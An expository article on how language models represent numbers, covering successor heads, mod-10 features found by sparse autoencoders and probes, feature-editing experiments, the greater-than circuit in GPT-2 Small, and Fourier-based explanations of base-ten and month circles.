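Gould and colleagues found that the successor head in Pythia-1.4B relies largely on the last digit of a token's index. The vectors for "3", "13" and "143" share one direction, those for "4", "14" and "144" share another, and so on for all ten digits. These directions are called mod-10 features because tokens share one when their indexes leave the same remainder after division by ten. Below, *f*₀ to *f*₉ are the features for remainders 0 to 9.

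### Finding the features with a sparse autoencoder

The search began with a sparse autoencoder, which learns from the vectors alone and uses no information about remainders. In its usual form, it approximates a vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *s*ⱼ(*x*) · *d*ⱼ

The directions *d*ⱼ and the constant vector *b* are the same for every token. The strengths *s*ⱼ(*x*) vary by token and are never negative. Training penalizes both the approximation error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Gould and colleagues allowed 512 directions and trained on MLP0 representations, mostly those of the numbers from 0 to 500. They ran the training 100 times. An autoencoder starts from random values, so each run may learn different directions.

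A feature can help to rebuild a vector without making any difference to the successor head. A token's most important feature is therefore defined as the one with the largest effect on the probability of the token's successor. When tokens are grouped by their remainder modulo ten, an average of 58.5% of the tokens in a group share the same most important feature.

The pattern is clear but incomplete. Some other feature mattered more for about four tokens in ten, perhaps because the autoencoder had split a group among several directions, or because the head relies on something else for those tokens. Even so, the autoencoder had about as many directions as numbers to rebuild, so it could have given most numbers their own direction. Many shared one instead, which suggests that the last digit is prominent in the vectors.

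The percentage alone would also fit a less interesting explanation. If a single feature were the most important one for every number, agreement within each group would be perfect and remainders would have nothing to do with it. The head's output rules this out. Because the OV matrix is linear, it's possible to pass one feature through the head by itself:

logits = *W*ᵤ · *W*ₒᵥ · *f*ᵢ

When the head receives *f*ᵢ, the feature for remainder *i*, its output favours tokens with remainder *i* + 1 after division by 10. For example, the output favours "4", "14", "24" and "34" for *f*₃, and numbers that end in 0 for *f*₉.

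A cycle of ten also explains why the hackathon team could not find a single "next" vector. If adding some vector *v* to each feature gave the next one, ten additions would lead from *f*₀ back to *f*₀, so 10*v*, and therefore *v*, would have to be zero. A matrix can produce the cycle. For example, if the ten features were points on a circle, 36 degrees apart, a rotation by 36 degrees would take each to the next and *f*₉ back to *f*₀. The April 2023 post on weekdays had guessed at something like a rotation.

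### Checks with a probe and with single neurons

Gould and colleagues also trained a linear probe to predict a number's remainder from its MLP0 representation, which yields one direction for each remainder. On average, these directions had a cosine of 0.71 with the autoencoder's features. Random directions in the model's 2,048-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so the agreement is too close to be accidental. Still, a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees, and some of that gap probably comes from the different aims of the two methods. A probe only has to tell the remainders apart, so its directions tilt away from anything else that varies among the numbers, whereas an autoencoder has to reconstruct that variation too.

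The probe also gave the right remainder for 94 of 102 ordinal tokens that are not numerals, a kind it had not been trained on. Guessing would get about ten right. This result is better evidence for a shared code than the cosine is, because a code found only in numerals might reflect only how people write numbers. The eight failures mean that the code does not take the same form in every ordinal token.

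Some individual neurons in MLP0 also fire with a period of ten, so their activity rises and falls in the same way over each run of ten numbers. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream when it fires, so these neurons are a plausible source of the features. Because the neurons are part of the model itself, their period of ten can't be a product of training an autoencoder or a probe.

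*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a model adds numbers. For each possible last digit of a sum, a search found a single neuron that separates sums ending in that digit from the rest. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen sum with the digit ranks above a randomly chosen sum without it. Chance is 0.5, and every digit had a neuron that scored at least 0.9 or, equally informative, at most 0.1. Each neuron contributed to the model's answer only when the sum ended in its digit. Automatically generated descriptions of the neurons did not include this pattern, and the description of one that tracks the digit 7 mentions years and US presidents.

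A rhythm of ten in a model's vectors does not guarantee that the last digit is readable, however. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, proved this with a simple construction that gives each number *n* a single coordinate:

*e*(*n*) = *A* · (last digit of *n*) + *B* · (*n* without its last digit)

With *A* = 1 and *B* = 0.01, the numbers 13 and 23 are at 3.01 and 3.02, and 14 is at 4.01. Numbers with the same last digit stay together, so a linear classifier can separate them. With *B* = 20, 13, 23 and 14 are at 23, 43 and 24. The last digits now cycle from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line, and since a linear classifier with ten classes can cut the line into at most ten stretches, it does barely better than guessing. The component with period ten is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on *A*.

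The same thing happens in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text. The LSTM's number vectors had a stronger period-ten component than the transformer's, but a probe could not read the last digit from them. Numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other ways that the groups overlapped. Periodic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence that a model separates numbers by last digit. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe results add the missing evidence by showing that the groups can be told apart.

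### Probes for other remainders

Gould and colleagues trained probes for every modulus from 2 to 25, including 7 and 12, the periods a model might be expected to use for days and months. The mod-7 probe failed on every weekday, and the mod-12 probe got 8 of the 12 months right.

The probe got no weekdays right, which shows that the weekdays share no usable period-seven code with the numbers, although random guessing would also get none right about a third of the time. The probe got eight of the twelve months right, compared with about one expected from guessing. This result is harder to interpret because the numbers from 1 to 12 all leave different remainders after division by twelve. A probe could therefore identify most months from the last digit and approximate size, without any code that repeats every twelve.

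The informative moduli are those that share no factor with ten, such as 3, 7 and 9. Success with 2 and 5 would add little, since a number's last digit already determines its remainder after division by either. Fu and colleagues tested moduli from 2 to 10 in eight pretrained models, using the embeddings of numbers below 1,000 instead of MLP0 representations. Their score, Cohen's kappa, is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect probe. Here are the results for five of the models.

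| Model | Mod 2 | Mod 3 | Mod 5 | Mod 7 | Mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | −10.4 | 98.4 | −12.8 | 99.4 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

The probes for moduli 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect in all eight models, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. The probe for 7 was close to chance in every model except DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The result for 3 is more surprising, because the probe was at chance in both GPT-2 models but nearly perfect in three of the others. The priority of ten is therefore less absolute than the 2023 experiments suggested. However, a large model may have room to store many facts about each number, including its remainder after division by 7, without using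 them all.

Numbers above nine need more than a last digit. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, pointed out that the successor-head experiments had not looked beyond the units. They trained a separate probe for each digit of the numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each probe maps a digit *d* to a point on a circle:

circle(*d*) = (cos(2π*d*/10), sin(2π*d*/10))

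The probes got every digit of a held-out number right 91% of the time in Llama and 92% in Mistral, averaged over all but the first few layers. With the numbers written in other bases, accuracy was mostly below 20%, although base 5 did somewhat better. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number was right less than 1% of the time. Mistral reads numbers one digit at a time, so a code for digits is unsurprising there. But Llama has a single token for every number below 1,000, and nothing in the token "375" marks it as a 3, a 7 and a 5.

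The mod-10 features thus look like the units part of a larger code, at least in these later models. (Why the code should follow base ten at all is the subject of the next section.)

### Editing a token's index

If the successor head reads the mod-10 features, replacing one with another should change its answer. Gould and colleagues did this by adding and subtracting features in a token's MLP0 representation. For "fifth", the edit is

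*m*(fifth) − *k* · *f*₅ + *k* · *f*₇

The edited vector should represent the seventh member of the same sequence. The successor head's top answer for this vector was "eighth". The head applied its usual step to the edited index, and the answer was still a position word, even though the edit used features that the autoencoder had found mostly in numerals. Both facts fit the hypothesis that a vector is the sum of an index part and a type part.

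The factor *k* sets the size of the swap, and it has to match how strongly the feature is present in the token's vector. A natural way to measure this is to project the vector onto the feature:

*k* = (*m*(fifth) · *f*₅) ÷ (*f*₅ · *f*₅)

Subtracting *k* · *f*₅ then removes exactly the part of the vector that lies along *f*₅. For example, if *f*₅ has length 1 and the vector's component along it is 3, then *k* is 3. A smaller *k* leaves some of the old digit in the vector.

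The effect of a wrong value depends on how the features are arranged. Suppose they lie on a circle, like the digits in Levy and Geva's probes, and the right value of *k* is 1. With *k* = 0.5, the edit leaves half of *f*₅ and adds half of *f*₇. The sum points along *f*₆, midway between them, so the head would answer "seventh". With *k* = 2, the edit leaves −*f*₅ + 2*f*₇, which points close to *f*₈, and the answer would be "ninth". If the features were ten perpendicular directions instead, a value that was too small would leave a mix of the old digit and the new one, without producing a third. A single failed edit is therefore weak evidence unless several values of *k* give the same failure.

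Levy and Geva avoided choosing an edit size by reversing the sign of a number's components on a digit's circle. This moves the digit to the opposite side of the circle, so editing the tens digit changes 375 to 325. They made the edit at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B, on prompts such as "375 + 0 =", and let the rest of the model run. The model gave exactly the intended number 15% of the time for hundreds, 10% for tens and 15% for units, compared with 0.1% for a random replacement. About half of the answers differed from the intended number by less than a change of one in the edited digit.

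Feucht and colleagues measured how far a vector lay from the centre of each circle, then moved it to the new angle at ten times that distance. They used directions found in plain addition to edit the model's answers about months, weekdays and hours, and the answers mostly changed as intended. They thought that needing such a large factor was a sign that the features alone might not fully override what later layers compute.

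These success rates are not comparable with those for the successor head, because Gould and colleagues passed the edited vector straight through one head and the unembedding, so no other component could restore the original number. Their experiment isolates what the head does with a feature, but it does not show how much an edit would change Pythia-1.4B's answer to a real prompt.

### Why edits towards smaller numbers fail

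Edits worked much better when the added remainder was larger than the original one than when it was smaller. With a larger remainder, they succeeded in 53% of cases for months and 89% for the numbers from 20 to 29. Guessing among twelve months would succeed about 8% of the time, so both results are good evidence that the head uses the features. The autoencoder may have learned features that fit numbers better than months, which would explain the gap between the two sequences.

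When the added remainder was smaller, the edits mostly failed. An edit that moves "35" towards 3 should give 33, but it gave 43. The last digit is correct, so the edit changed the units as intended, but something else made the head produce the number above 35 instead of the one below it.

Successor heads have a greater-than bias, meaning that they favour members of a sequence that come after the input over those that come before it. Anthropic's replication in an 18-layer model, which covered letters, days and months as well as numbers, found the same bias in the model's best successor head. After the successor itself, the head promoted later members of the same list, such as "3" and "4" for the input "1", and it almost always suppressed earlier ones.

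The mod-10 features cannot be the source of the bias. When *f*₃ alone passes through the head, the output favours tokens with remainder 4, but not large ones over small ones. The numbers 3 and 93 share this feature, and most numbers above 3 are below 93, so the feature cannot determine which tokens are larger than the input. The head must therefore use some other numeric information in the token's vector.

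A toy model shows how the two kinds of information could combine. Suppose the logit for an output number *n*, given the input number *a*, is the sum of a digit part and an order part. The digit part is 4 if *n* ends in the digit that the features promote, and 0 otherwise. The order part is −0.05 · (*n* − *a* − 5)², which peaks at *n* = *a* + 5. For the input "35", the features promote a last digit of 6, which an edit changes to 3.

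| Output | Order part | Total before the edit | Total after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | −2.45 | −2.45 | 1.55 |
| 36 | −0.80 | **3.20** | −0.80 |
| 43 | −0.45 | −0.45 | **3.55** |
| 53 | −8.45 | −8.45 | −4.45 |

The toy head increments 35 correctly, but after the edit it outputs 43. It would make the same mistake with every edit towards a smaller digit, because the matching number in the next ten always lies closer to the peak of the order part. Edits towards a larger digit would all work. The real head is less regular, but its failures also occur with edits towards a smaller digit.

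The bias toward slightly larger numbers can also handle carrying, without a separate rule for the tens. To increment 39, a head has to change the tens digit as well as the units. The feature *f*₉ promotes numbers that end in 0, such as 30, 40 and 50. In the toy model, the order part for the input 39 is highest at 44, so 40 gets the top score among them. The idea that L12H0 carries this way is an inference from its errors, and an experiment on the tens digit would test it better.

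It may seem odd that a linear map could compare two numbers. But the order part expands into three pieces:

−0.05 · (*n* − *a* − 5)² = 0.1 · *a* · *n* + (0.5 · *n* − 0.05 · *n*²) − 0.05 · (*a* + 5)²

The first piece is proportional to the input *a*, so the head can produce it if the token's vector contains a component that grows with the number. The second is the same for every input, so a component common to all numbers can supply it. The third is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect their order. A linear map is therefore enough if the vector contains a measure of size.

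In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose that language models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The line directly represents the number's size. The circle of period 100 could also support a preference for slightly larger numbers, because it changes slowly from one number to the next.

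There is some evidence against size as the source, at least in other models. Levy and Geva asked Llama 3 8B which of two numbers below 1,000 was larger, using pairs that differed in only one digit. The model was wrong 6% of the time when the units differed, 3% when the tens differed and 8% when the hundreds differed. If it compared sizes, it should have found 121 and 122 much harder to tell apart than 121 and 721. They also found that when the model added several numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit, often not the units. Perhaps the successor head gets information about order from the higher digits instead. The edits described so far can't separate the two possibilities, because all of those made to the successor head's input concern the units.

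Feucht and colleagues found a related mistake when they moved number information between prompts in Llama-3.1-8B. When they transplanted the result of a question about months into an addition prompt, the model sometimes favoured 114 where 14 was correct. The last two digits transferred correctly, but the hundreds digit did not. Similarly, with "35" and 43, the edited digit is right but a higher one is wrong.

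### The greater-than circuit in GPT-2 Small

Researchers had found a preference for larger numbers in a language model before anyone connected it with successor heads. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 Small sentences about, for example, a war that began in 1732. Each sentence stopped after "17", the first two digits of the end year, and they looked at which two digits the model predicted next. A sensible answer is greater than 32. They subtracted the total probability of the years up to and including the starting year from the total probability of the later ones. The difference averaged 81.7 percentage points, and the probabilities changed sharply at the starting year.

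They traced this behaviour to a circuit of attention heads and MLPs. Heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the starting year and carry it to the end of the sentence, where their output promotes that same year. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 then use this output. MLPs 9, 10 and 11 directly promote years after the starting one, while MLP8 acts mostly through those three. When only this circuit received the real year and the rest of the model received a sentence with the year changed to 01, the model kept 89.5% of its performance.

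The greater-than comparison takes several neurons, because each neuron always promotes the same set of years, with only the strength varying, while the right set depends on the starting year. In MLP10, the ten most important neurons together produced a rough version of greater-than, and adding more made it sharper.

The circuit includes L9H1, the successor head of GPT-2 Small, which affects the output directly and also feeds MLP9. This overlap suggests that the two mechanisms are related, but they are not the same. In the circuit, the heads mainly pass the year to later MLPs, which compute the comparison. A successor head's bias appears when a token's vector passes through the head's OV matrix and the unembedding, with no later MLP involved. MLP0 has already processed the vector, but it receives only that one token, so it cannot compare it with another.

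The circuit also resembles the bias in operating where it shouldn't. Given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 Small still predicted years after 32, using the same components. On a prompt of the form "1732 is smaller than 17", the model repeated 32. Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and a general grasp of order.

They also could not show that the circuit depends on the numbers being neatly ordered in the vectors. The starting years lay in order along a curve in the input to the MLPs, but deleting the dimensions that contained the curve changed little. After they erased all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output, the difference in probability was still 64.7 points. Similarly, the successor head's source of order is unknown, and although a component that grows with the number would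 be enough to produce the bias, finding one in the vectors would not show that the head uses it.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* later reanalyzed the same task and found traces of both kinds of information. It replaced the MLPs of GPT-2 Small with cross-layer transcoders, networks that imitate MLPs using sparse features. The most influential features for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" promoted large numbers. Other features followed the last digit. One promoted even years after odd ones, and another promoted multiples of five. A third responded mainly to years ending in 1 and promoted numbers ending in 2, as the successor head does with *f*₁. However, Goodfire picked the clearest features by hand from a single prompt, so the result does not show how common such features are.

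### Where the features stop working

Editing the mod-10 features does not steer the successor head on days or letters. Yet the head increments both, so it must get their index from something else, and the mod-10 features cannot fully explain how it works. The original claim of a common representation is well supported for numbers, and the edits partly extend it to position words and months, but not to days or letters.

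The autoencoder's training tokens may be part of the cause. They include some 500 numbers but only seven weekdays, so the autoencoder gains very little by learning a direction that helps only with weekdays. If the weekdays have an index code that resembles the numbers' code but points in a somewhat different direction, features learned from numbers would miss it. Retraining on a more balanced set would not be a simple fix, because an autoencoder with 512 directions can easily give each of the seven weekdays and 26 letters its own direction.

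A newer experiment on Llama-3.1-8B gives another reason not to treat such features as the whole mechanism. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked the model 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?" It answered 36.3% correctly. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights on some of the questions raised its accuracy to 71.9%. The fine-tuning also brought the model's vectors closer to ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50. The fit, measured by R² (1 is perfect), rose by 0.23 on average for these periods and by only about 0.04 for others. The model became better at months by making its base-ten code more precise rather than developing one with period twelve.

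Todd and colleagues then fine-tuned a second copy without showing it any correct answers. They trained it only to move its vectors for the starting month and the number of added months onto ideal circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 20. This copy reached 73.3% accuracy. But when they copied only the sharpened circles into the original model, its accuracy rose just from 36.3% to 37.3%, no better than copying random directions. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Training the model towards cleaner circles evidently changed other things that the answers depended on.

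That experiment tested a different model on a harder task, so it does not contradict the edits in Pythia-1.4B. Swapping *f*₅ for *f*₇ changes which digit the vector encodes, while sharpening makes the same digit clearer. The successor head responds to the swap, as the "eighth" result shows. But when an edited feature fails to steer the head on "Tuesday" or "G", we can't tell whether those tokens lack the feature or the head needs other parts of the vector to change too.

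## Why the number features repeat every ten

The mod-10 features in Pythia-1.4B correspond to a number's last digit, but the model receives "143" as a single token, not as separate digits. It has to learn which numbers to group together from how people use them. Describing the number vectors as sums of waves shows how one matrix could add one to any number and where a period of ten could come from.

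### A last digit as a sum of waves

A Fourier feature encodes a number *n* as a point on a circle, using two coordinates that repeat every *T* numbers:

wave(*n*, *T*) = (cos(360° · *n*/*T*), sin(360° · *n*/*T*))

With a period of 10, each number is 36 degrees further around the circle than the one before, so 13 lands on the same point as 3. With a period of 2, even numbers share one point and odd numbers share the opposite point.

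A few such waves are enough to specify a last digit. Take the property "*n* leaves remainder *r* after division by ten", counted as 1 if true and 0 if false, and write *d* for *n* − *r*. Then

property = (1 + 2 cos 36°*d* + 2 cos 72°*d* + 2 cos 108°*d* + 2 cos 144°*d* + cos 180°*d*) ÷ 10

The five cosines have periods of 10, 5, 10/3, 5/2 and 2. If *d* is a multiple of ten, every cosine equals 1 and the bracket adds up to 10. Otherwise the terms sum to zero. For example, when *d* = 1, the four cosines that get doubled are 0.81, 0.31, −0.31 and −0.81, which sum to zero, and the last cosine is −1, which cancels the 1 at the front. So a set of ten mod-10 features and a set of waves with these periods can carry the same information.

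A model could work with fewer than five waves. The table lists each candidate digit's score by its distance from the correct digit, first for the period-10 wave alone and then for the sum of the waves with periods 10, 5 and 2.

| Distance from the correct digit | Period 10 only | Periods 10, 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −0.31 | −2.12 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.50 |
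| 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

With only one wave, the neighbouring digits score almost as high as the right one. The period-2 wave lowers their scores because an even digit's neighbours are always odd, and vice versa.

This description also predicts which remainders a probe can read. A code for decimal digits contains waves that fit a whole number of times into 10 or 100, such as those with periods 4 and 20, but no wave with period 7. When Gould and colleagues trained probes for the moduli from 2 to 25, those for 2, 4, 5, 10 and 20 tied for the best accuracy on held-out numbers. The six worst were for 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 and 23. (The probe for 25 did not reach the top group, although 25 also divides 100.)

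### Adding one as a rotation

Adding one to a number turns its point by 36 degrees at period 10, by 72 degrees at period 5 and by 180 degrees at period 2. The angle is the same for every starting number, so the new coordinates are fixed mixtures of the old ones:

cos(*θ* + 36°) = 0.81 cos *θ* − 0.59 sin *θ*

sin(*θ* + 36°) = 0.59 cos *θ* + 0.81 sin *θ*

An OV matrix multiplies coordinates by constants and adds the results, so it can perform this rotation. The head can write the rotated code in whatever directions the unembedding uses to score the output numbers, and these don't have to be the directions of the original circle.

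This is a mathematical argument about what a head could do, not a measurement of one. Gould and colleagues found that each mod-10 feature makes L12H0 favour the next digit, as a rotation would. But if the ten features point in independent directions, a matrix could also send each to the next through arbitrary pairings, without a circle. Measuring the angles inside the head would help distinguish these two mechanisms.

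Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, ran a related test on Gemma4-12B, a model that accepts both text and images. They found a set of 22 directions in a late layer that controls the model's answers to sums. Within the space of those directions, they fitted a single matrix, restricted to rotations and reflections, to map each number's average vector to the next number's. For numbers left out of the fitting, the matrix's output was closest to the correct successor 67% of the time. The same matrix, fitted only on written addition, did about as well on subtraction and on problems shown as images (65% to 70%), while random rotations almost never worked.

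So adding one is only roughly a rotation in that model. Repeating the step made the result progressively worse, and when Juan and colleagues applied the matrix inside the running model, the model produced the complete correct answer only 9.5% of the time. They regard the rotation as a regularity in how the numbers are arranged, not as the model's method of counting. The vectors also come from the end of an arithmetic problem, far from the input to a successor head.

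Adding a variable amount is harder. If *a* and *b* both vary, then

cos(*θ*ₐ + *θ*ᵦ) = cos *θ*ₐ · cos *θ*ᵦ − sin *θ*ₐ · sin *θ*ᵦ

and the model has to multiply one code by the other. An attention head with a given attention pattern can only add up what it reads from the two positions. In GPT-J, according to *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, attention heads mostly carry the two codes to the end of the prompt, and MLPs combine them there.

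Carrying, as in the step from 29 to 30, is a separate problem because the short waves fix only the last digit. A wave of period 100 would provide the tens without a special rule, since every step, including that one, rotates it by 3.6 degrees. A separate circle for the tens digit, like those Levy and Geva's probes found, would be harder to update. The tens digit changes only on every tenth step, so its rotation depends on the units digit, and a linear map cannot create that dependence. The head would then need something more, such as its preference for slightly larger numbers.

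### Periodic vectors appear almost everywhere

To find out which periods a model uses, researchers list its number embeddings in order and compute their Fourier spectrum. Writing *e*(*n*) for the embedding of *n*, the strength of period *T* among *N* numbers is

power(*T*) = ‖ Σₙ *e*(*n*) · exp(−2π*i* · *n*/*T*) ‖² ÷ *N*

A spike is a period with much higher power than neighbouring periods. Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent models such as xLSTM, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that learn one fixed vector per word.

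Fu and colleagues found the same spikes without using a model, by counting how often each number occurs in a body of web text. The counts have peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, which is not very surprising, since people write 50 and 200 more often than 47 and 203. An embedding could therefore acquire a spike just by recording how common each number is.

Their theorem explains why such a spike may be of little use. Sort the numbers into ten groups by last digit. The between-class scatter measures how far the groups' averages lie from the overall average, and the within-class scatter measures how far the numbers lie from the average of their own group. If Φ is the total power at period 10 and at the shorter periods 10/2, 10/3 and so on down to 10/9, then

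total between-class scatter = Φ ÷ *N*

With no power at these periods, the ten averages coincide, so a linear probe that relies on differences between the averages cannot beat guessing. Fu and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can, which is slightly too strong. Suppose that 0, 2 and 4 lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and that 1, 3 and 5 lie at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so there is no power at period 2, but a linear probe that splits the line at zero still classifies four of the six correctly as even or odd.

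The other half of the theorem matters more here. Power guarantees that the averages differ, but a probe also needs the groups not to overlap. Its best chance is the direction *v* with the largest ratio

(between-class scatter along *v*) ÷ (within-class scatter along *v*)

The one-line construction from the previous section places each number at its last digit plus *B* times the number formed by its remaining digits. For the numbers below 1,000, the between-class scatter is 8.25 whatever the value of *B*. As *B* rises from 0.01 to 20, the within-class scatter rises from 0.083 to about 333,000, so the ratio of between-class to within-class scatter falls from 99 to 0.000025.

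### What makes the last digit readable

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, changing one thing at a time. The score is again Cohen's kappa, in which 1/*T* is the accuracy of guessing:

kappa = 100 · (accuracy − 1/*T*) ÷ (1 − 1/*T*)

For last digits *T* is 10, so a kappa of 85.4 corresponds to 87% accuracy and a kappa of 28.8 to 36%.

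| Model and training text | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, ordinary text | 85.4 |
| Transformer, at most eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Transformer, context cut to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Transformer, at most two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Transformer, one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Transformer, context cut to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Transformer, numbers taken from other documents | 28.8 |
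| Transformer, numbers drawn at random by frequency | near 0 |
| LSTM with added residual connections, ordinary text | 39 |
| LSTM, ordinary text | near 0 |

All of these models developed the spikes, even those whose probes did no better than guessing. So frequency alone explains the spikes, but it doesn't explain why probes can read the last digit in only some of the models.

Two of the changes separate the sources of information. In one, the model could not attend from one number to another, but each number kept its surrounding words. Kappa was still 45.0, so ordinary words carry a good deal of information about last digits. Prices that end in 99 and round percentages may be part of the reason. In the other, Fu and colleagues replaced each text's numbers with a run of numbers from elsewhere in the corpus. This kept realistic sequences of numbers but broke their connection with the words,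 and kappa fell to 28.8. The model evidently learns from both the surrounding words and the other numbers.

The architecture matters as much as the text. The LSTM had strong spikes, but its best scatter ratio was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to a running sum as a transformer does, raised the LSTM's kappa from near zero to 39. The optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights, had a smaller effect. The transformer's kappa was 72.1 with AdamW, the optimizer used for the LSTM, and 85.4 with the newer Muon.

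A readable code may also help a model learn arithmetic. Fu and colleagues then trained two of the transformers on six-digit and nine-digit addition, and the one pretrained on ordinary text learned faster than the one pretrained on random numbers. But the comparison is loose because the second model had also missed everything else about numbers that a model can learn from text.

### Learning from addition alone

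Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on only addition problems, to remove the influence of human text. The probes for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect when the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into three-digit tokens. When the sums were small enough for each number to fit in one token, the probes stayed near chance, and the spectrum varied with the optimizer and the random starting point.

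Fu and colleagues trace the difference to carrying between tokens. When a sum spans several tokens, the model has to produce each one as a remainder modulo 1,000. For example, 700 + 800 leaves 500 in one token and carries 1 to the thousands token. Remainders wrap around, so a circle is a natural way to represent them. When every number is a single token, the model doesn't have to wrap around and can solve the problems in other ways.

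They then repeated the experiment with six-digit addition in three bases. The model trained in base 10 learned remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, while the one trained in base 15 learned them modulo 3, 5 and 15. This is strong evidence that the periods come from how numbers are written rather than anything special about ten.

The model trained in base 16 learned none of them. Fu and colleagues' explanation is that 10 and 15 split into factors with no common divisor (2 × 5 and 3 × 5), so a model can work out two small remainders independently and combine them, while 16 (2 × 2 × 2 × 2) does not split this way. This is plausible, but base 16 is the only failure supporting it. Base 16 also contains an easier subproblem, since whether a sum is even depends only on whether the two numbers are even, and the model did not learn that either. Training in bases 9 and 12 would be a good test, because the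 explanation predicts failure in base 9 and success in base 12.

### Why months form a circle

Months and weekdays have no digits, but language models often arrange them in circles too. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle of months from how often pairs of months appear near each other in text.

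Their argument starts from a table with a row and a column for each month. Each entry compares how often two months occur together with how often they would by chance:

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) ÷ ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

Here *P*ᵢ is the frequency of month *i*, and *P*ᵢⱼ is the frequency with which *i* and *j* occur together. Simple word-embedding methods learn vectors that reproduce the strongest patterns (the leading eigenvectors) in such a table. Suppose that the entries depend only on the gap between the months, so that January and February go together as much as November and December. Moving every month forward by one then leaves the table unchanged. Its patterns have to survive the same shift, and waves around the year do. The embedding of month *m* becomes

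(*a*₁ cos 30°*m*, *a*₁ sin 30°*m*, *a*₂ cos 60°*m*, *a*₂ sin 60°*m*, …)

Because co-occurrence declines smoothly as the gap grows, the slowest wave is the strongest, and the first two coordinates trace a circle.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extend the theory to other kinds of symmetry and test it on the months, using 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The gap between two months alone accounted for 87% of the variation in the table. In the resulting embeddings, the typical step from one month to the next was 31 degrees, compared with 30 for a perfect circle.

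The circle doesn't depend on months appearing together. Karkada and colleagues erased all the month-to-month entries from a much larger table of English words, and the months (leaving out the ambiguous "May") still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also follow the seasons, which is enough to place the months. Similarly, Fu and colleagues found that a number's last digit remains partly readable when the model is given each number only among words.

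The same mathematics would give numbers a wave of period 10 if numbers ten apart appeared together more often than numbers nine or eleven apart. Karkada and colleagues tested months, years and places, so applying their result to last digits is an inference. Their proofs also cover only simple word embeddings, although the predicted shapes match those in large language models fairly well. Language models can also use context. When a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month, the model's vectors for the months become more circular from layer to layer.

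The edits to L12H0 shifted months using features that repeat every ten, although the theory predicts a period of twelve for months. Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B used its base-ten number code to answer questions about months. A model may therefore learn a circular representation of the twelve months from the calendar and still rely on something else to get from one month to another.

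### From a visible pattern to one the model uses

Only an intervention can show whether a model uses a periodic pattern, and the results have differed between models. Juan and colleagues looked for the directions that control arithmetic answers and ranked them by how closely they matched Fourier features. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the 11 closest matches had about 84% of the effect of changing all 16. In Gemma4-12B, changing the 11 closest of 22 had only 23% of the full effect, even though its late layers also arrange the results of sums in a clear circle of ten.

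*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* reports strong evidence that GPT-J uses the study's number helix when it adds. Replacing a number's vector in an addition problem with an approximation based on the helix raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a smooth polynomial curve. The helix also worked well for subtracting 23, which is a fixed step like a successor head's, but less well for dividing by 5.

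Even when a model uses a circle, the circle's shape does not show which step the model takes around it. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, studied tasks such as naming the day two days after a given one. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found a small set of neurons for each of seven kinds of sequence, including days, months and letters. They switched off one task's neurons while the model answered a question from another task, then gave those neurons the values they had taken on a question from their own task. Values from a question with the same step repaired more of the damage than values from a question with a different step, by 0.651 on a scale where 1 is all of the damage. Both sets of values came from the same task, with the same circle, so the difference was due to the step.

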